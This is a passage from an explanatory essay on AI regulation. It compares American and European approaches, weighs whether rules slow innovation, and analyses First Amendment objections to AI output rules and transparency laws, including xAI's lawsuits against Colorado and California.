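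If light regulation explains why the United States leads Europe in technology, a horizontal AI law could put that lead at risk. Google, Amazon and Meta are American, and Europe, with its stricter rules, has produced few companies like them. Compliance also takes money that companies could otherwise spend on products.

#### Bradford's three models

Bradford's *Digital Empires* offers popular terms for this contrast. She calls the American approach market-driven, meaning the government leaves the digital economy largely to companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, for example, protects online platforms from liability for deciding which users' posts to remove. The European approach is rights-driven. The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms follow detailed procedures when they moderate posts, to protect users' free speech. China's approach is state-driven, meaning the government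 directs technology towards its own goals, including surveillance.

Bradford describes the market-driven model without defending it, so citing her as an authority for light regulation misreads her. According to Cohen, she acknowledges in her book that American platforms invoked free speech while their services spread disinformation and hate. She also notes that many companies that championed digital rights gave in to authoritarian governments' demands for censorship and surveillance. Bradford expects the European model, rather than the American one, to become the main alternative to China's.

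Her reviewers question whether "market-driven" is an accurate description. Cohen argues that American law defines markets, grants companies immunities and interprets unlawful conduct narrowly, rather than simply leaving companies alone. Section 230 supports Cohen's point, since the immunity exists only because Congress enacted it. American trade negotiators also spent years trying to stop other countries from restricting data flows. On this view, technology companies grew up under laws that favoured them.

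Huq doubts that Bradford's models fit the United States and Europe well, although he thinks the state-driven model fits China. He stresses that the United States competes with other countries by developing technology for economic and military purposes. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app within 270 days or face a ban, and the government has restricted exports of advanced chips. These actions fit poorly with a model in which the government leaves the digital economy to the market. Huq also rejects the idea that Europe is winning a contest to set the world's rules. He expects countries to agree mainly on less important questions, because rivalry between the United States and China will prevent broader agreement.

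These criticisms complicate the premise, but a supporter of light regulation can fairly reply that the American system, whatever one calls it, placed fewer duties on technology companies than Europe's did, and that Europe's duties may have held its companies back.

#### Other reasons for Europe's lag

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford argues that Europe's digital rules do not explain the gap. Her best evidence is that Europe had already failed to produce leading technology companies before 2010, when European and American regulation did not yet differ greatly, according to Tal Zarsky's summary of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews. She also observes that regulators have enforced the GDPR mostly against American companies, with little sign that it stifled their innovation.

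She offers four other explanations:

| Obstacle in Europe | American contrast |
|---|---|
| Member states apply even common rules differently, so a company that expands across Europe faces extra costs | A more integrated home market |
| Start-ups depend on bank loans, and banks avoid risk | More venture capital, and more government investment in military technology |
| Bankruptcy law favours creditors, and the culture discourages risk | Bankruptcy law that is easier on people whose businesses fail |
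| Strict immigration rules and no common visa scheme make it hard to recruit foreigners | Higher salaries and closer links between universities and industry |

A single law for all AI would leave American venture capital, bankruptcy law and salaries largely unchanged. Bradford therefore advises the United States to protect digital rights more strongly. She thinks the EU should keep its protections and reform its capital markets and immigration rules.

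Bradford attributes the American lead partly to military investment, which is public money, so the lead owes something to government spending as well as to private enterprise. She also points to Europe's fragmented market, which is partly a problem of regulation, though she blames the complexity of the rules more than their strictness. The United States could create the same problem for itself if dozens of states pass different AI laws. Her argument offers some support for a single federal law, but only one that replaced stronger state laws, which none of the leading bills in Congress would do.

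#### Does regulation slow innovation?

Bradford's timing argument shows that strict digital rules cannot be the whole reason for Europe's lag, but the rules Europe adopted after 2010 may still have done harm. The experience of large American companies also reveals little about small European ones, which have less money for lawyers and compliance staff.

One of her examples also supports both sides, because it shows that a rule can lead to a new product and strengthen a dominant company at the same time. After the GDPR took effect, Apple introduced a feature that let users stop apps such as Instagram and TikTok from tracking them. Bradford presents this as regulation encouraging innovation. But Apple could still use data that the other companies lost, which gave it an advantage in advertising. Bradford accepts that digital regulation sometimes hinders innovation, but argues that governments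 do not inevitably have to choose between the two.

Studies have not clearly established how the GDPR affected innovation. Researchers can compare innovation before and after the law, but they have no otherwise identical Europe without it to use as a control group. Zarsky reports in Jotwell that some studies found less innovation in cutting-edge projects and more in areas related to compliance, while others found effects that partly offset each other. He accepts much of Bradford's argument but thinks European limits on data use will probably significantly affect AI development there.

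The GDPR is also an imperfect guide to the AI Act. It restricts the use of personal data, which many AI developers need, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties mostly require testing, documentation and oversight. Much of that work costs about the same however many customers a provider has, so the duties could burden small providers most. Nobody can measure the effect yet, because the duties will not begin to apply until December 2027.

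Even then, researchers will have to decide what counts as a loss. If the Act keeps a discriminatory hiring tool off the market, researchers who count new products will find less innovation, even though the law worked as intended.

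## First Amendment objections to output rules and risk reports

Even if Congress decided that a risk-tiered law suited the country, courts could strike down parts of it under the First Amendment. AI companies argue that rules about what a system may output restrict speech, and that required risk assessments and disclosures are compelled speech, meaning speech that the government makes a person or company produce.

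Both objections apply to only part of a law like the EU AI Act, because some duties, such as giving staff a way to stop the system, don't require anyone to say anything. The objections matter most for duties to change a model's answers and to write impact assessments. In both cases, much depends on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification a court demands before it upholds the law.

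### Is AI output protected speech?

A law that forbids certain answers singles out speech by its content. If those answers are protected speech, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Eugene Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output is probably protected much as human writing is, with the usual exceptions, such as defamation. Scholars disagree about whose speech it would be. Salib (2024) reviews the possible speakers in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggested in a 2023 essay, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, that in many common cases the output is the speech of the system's creators. Cass Sunstein attributes it to users. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton wrote that nothing in existing law rules out speech rights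 for the AI itself.

Salib rejects all three answers because he thinks nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating through a language model's outputs. In 2011 the Supreme Court protected video games because designers use them to convey ideas. The designer of *Papers, Please*, for example, in which the player works as a border agent in a totalitarian state, had to make sure that the game did not end up praising totalitarianism. By contrast, the makers of a language model want a system that can produce almost any text. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message about them. Users ask because they want something they have not already thought of. The AI has no constitutional rights, and Salib argues that a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

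This argument is convincing for rootworms but less convincing for politics. Developers can train a model to handle contested subjects in a particular way, and a company that deliberately gave its chatbot a political slant would be in much the same position as the game designer. Salib allows for narrow exceptions, but they grow as developers gain more control over the opinions in their models' output.

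He also accepts that the First Amendment gives AI output some protection, because people have an interest in reading it and using it to produce their own speech. Courts are more lenient when they review laws that burden such interests. *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that courts have focused too much on who the speaker is, given that the law has protected listeners for half a century.

The level of scrutiny could determine how cautious a safety law may be. Salib thinks a ban on giving instructions for making VX, a nerve agent, might survive strict scrutiny. But because users often find ways around a model's safeguards, he also wants regulators to be able to act when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, which suggests that someone could get more dangerous instructions from it. A court might find that this safety margin restricts too much speech.

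Barthold (2026) is much more hostile to such laws. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, he argues that most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, restrict speech based on its content and would fail strict scrutiny.

Courts have mostly avoided the question. In *Garcia*, a case over a teenager's suicide, the court expressly left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. xAI raised the issue again in July 2026, when it challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. In September, the court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had sued late and not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed.

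Kaminski and the technology scholar Meg Leta Jones question why the speaker should matter so much. In *Constructing AI Speech* (2024), they point out that an AI system's lack of human intent is a puzzle for speech law but not for consumer protection or risk regulation, which address different issues raised by the same system. This distinction is useful to a legislator choosing what kind of law to write, but it does not resolve the constitutional objection, because a court can still find that a law labelled "risk regulation" restricts speech.

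### A political answer and a hiring score

Suppose a chatbot answers a voter who asks whether the minimum wage should rise, and an employer's software gives a job applicant 41 points out of 100 before the employer rejects her. Some of the First Amendment arguments for protecting the chatbot's answer do not apply to the applicant's score.

The listener argument is strongest for the chatbot, because the voter wants help forming an opinion and a state that could choose the chatbot's answers could influence an election. The employer is also a kind of listener, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. But a law against discriminatory hiring can govern how the employer treats the applicant while leaving the employer free to read and discuss the score.

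Supporters of AI anti-discrimination rules rely on this distinction between speech and conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring will require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, but that this does not make the ban a regulation of speech. An employer who uses a score that leads to the same rejections should not have a better defence than one who posts the sign.

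The argument that output is its creator's speech can be stronger for the score. If a programmer writes a formula that awards ten points for a university degree, the result directly reflects the programmer's opinion of what makes a good employee. Austin and Levy (2025) argue that how an algorithm works matters constitutionally, and they oppose protection for the output of machine learning. Colorado's 2026 law covers both hand-written formulas and learned models, but on that view the formula would have a better claim to protection, even if both rejected the same woman.

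How an output is used seems a better guide. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* notes that one system may work as a search engine, a companion or an agent that takes action, and that speech law may treat these functions differently. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, thinks many AI outputs are protected but asks what a regulation is meant to do and how enforcing it would affect speech. By that test, a rule about rejecting applicants is much easier to defend than a rule about chatbots' political opinions.

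The argument that the law regulates conduct rather than speech is weaker when the law applies to the developer, which does not make the hiring decisions. A duty to retrain a general-purpose model changes what the model can output before any employer has used it.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, which required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company claimed that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to alter its training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very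 fabric of AI systems".

xAI relied partly on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. The comparison has limits. The designer would have written each site herself, whereas nobody at xAI writes the answers of its chatbot, Grok. The 2024 law's "high-risk" category also did not cover ordinary conversation, so the law did not tell Grok what to say to a voter.

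Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that xAI also called terms such as "reasonable care" too vague and said that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders. The company objected to an exemption for AI used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which it said treated people differently by race without adequate justification.

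The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, but its complaint relied only on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, not on free speech. The department argued that Colorado would hold companies liable for unequal results on the basis of "statistics alone", which would lead them to adjust their models by race or sex. It said this would mean deliberate discrimination in hiring, where one applicant's gain is another's loss. It also challenged the diversity exemption.

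The department's concern is real, since a company can raise one group's selection rate by holding that group's applicants to a lower standard. But a company can also remove a criterion that has nothing to do with the job, which helps people without sorting them by race or sex. Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" differences, and a duty of reasonable care does not impose a quota. The department's theory would also apply well beyond AI, because American employment law has long restricted some neutral practices that have unequal effects.

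No court has yet ruled on these claims, though a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. Scace calls the order a temporary restraining order, but Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked the court to suspend deadlines and cancel a hearing. The order therefore reflects an agreement about timing and does not indicate that xAI was likely to win.

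The suit continued after the law it challenged was replaced. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement during the case. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its rules to make that request. On 8 October the case was still pending and enforcement was suspended, with a hearing on the rules due on 26 October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

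xAI now has less to attack. The duty of care is gone, and the replacement law excludes general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets or configures for important decisions, provided that their usage policies forbid such use. An amended complaint would probably have to treat the remaining notices and documents as compelled speech.

### Three tests for compelled speech

When a law makes a company publish information, courts choose among three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

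| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law may survive |
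| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

A company that wants to defeat a disclosure law therefore tries to show that the disclosure is not commercial speech, or at least that it is controversial. Courts reviewed most factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer* until *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the disclosures concerned abortion, which it did not consider an "uncontroversial" topic.

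Companies can now argue that even a true statement is too controversial for the lenient test. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for western states, at first read *NIFLA* narrowly. In 2019 it upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, because the warning did not make the shops take sides in a heated political dispute. Courts later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. If scientific disagreement is enough to make a statement too controversial, many statements about AI risk would also fail the lenient test.

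Some judges and companies would go further and limit *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe this as a minority view.

### The Ninth Circuit and risk reports

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California reporting requirements under strict scrutiny. The first made social media companies report how they moderated posts under state-set categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court held that the reports were not commercial speech, because companies had to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It suggested that California could still make companies disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

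The second case is the closest precedent for AI impact assessments. California had required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children and to say how they would reduce those risks. The court objected that this made companies "opine on and mitigate the risk" of children seeing harmful content. An AI impact assessment also requires opinions, because the maker of a hiring tool, for example, must decide which harms are foreseeable, how serious they are and how much risk is acceptable.

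However, a service that reports on which content might harm children has to judge other people's speech, and the state could use such reports to encourage censorship. Assessing a hiring tool does not involve that kind of judgement. The Ninth Circuit itself said that requiring businesses to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government might not be a problem.

A November 2026 ruling on climate reports makes that difference look less important. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held that requiring large companies to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks probably violates the First Amendment, even though companies do not have to judge anyone else's speech in those reports.

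The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it found that requiring them to report indirect emissions from sources they do not control, such as suppliers, was probably unconstitutional. A rule requiring companies to report a number may therefore still violate the First Amendment.

These decisions do not bind courts everywhere. Colorado, for instance, is in the Tenth Circuit, whose judges may read *NIFLA* differently.

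### xAI's suit against California

The Ninth Circuit is now considering a disclosure law written for AI, California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, including the data's sources, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

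xAI claims that the law compels speech and should face strict scrutiny. It also argues that the law is vague and takes its trade secrets, since even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because people could use them to compare AI models on the market. xAI had argued that the law was meant to root out bias, citing a remark in a legislative document. Bernal answered that the remark came from a supporter of the bill and that the law requires no disclosures about bias.

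California won, but under a more demanding test than it wanted. Bernal thought the disclosures might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the case was so far from the misleading advertising in *Zauderer*. He said it was too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

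The appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must still post their summaries in the meantime. Even a win for California at this stage would leave the underlying claims undecided.

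### Writing reports that courts might uphold

Sokhansanj and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, think AI transparency laws could survive First Amendment challenges. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements and to connect each disclosure to a product, especially where it would help customers evaluate a model. They also warn against making companies adopt the government's position on a disputed issue.

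For the hiring tool, this advice favours requiring the company to publish how many men and women the tool selected, rather than to say whether it poses a risk of discrimination. The company could still object that the state had chosen a contested measure of fairness. Requiring several measures, with no official label such as "biased", would weaken that objection. But the public would also learn less from the report about whether anyone should use the tool.

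Confidential reports to a regulator may be easier to defend than public ones, because the company does not have to criticise its own product to customers. But confidentiality does not exempt a report from First Amendment review. California's assessments of risks to children were confidential, and companies had to submit them only when the attorney general asked. The Ninth Circuit still applied the First Amendment, reasoning that the law required companies to create the reports.

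California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could raise harder questions than AB 2013. Both laws make frontier developers publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks. A framework that a company already follows resembles the existing moderation policies that the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could make companies disclose. But a public estimate of how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon is much closer to the opinions about risk that the court has refused to let California demand.
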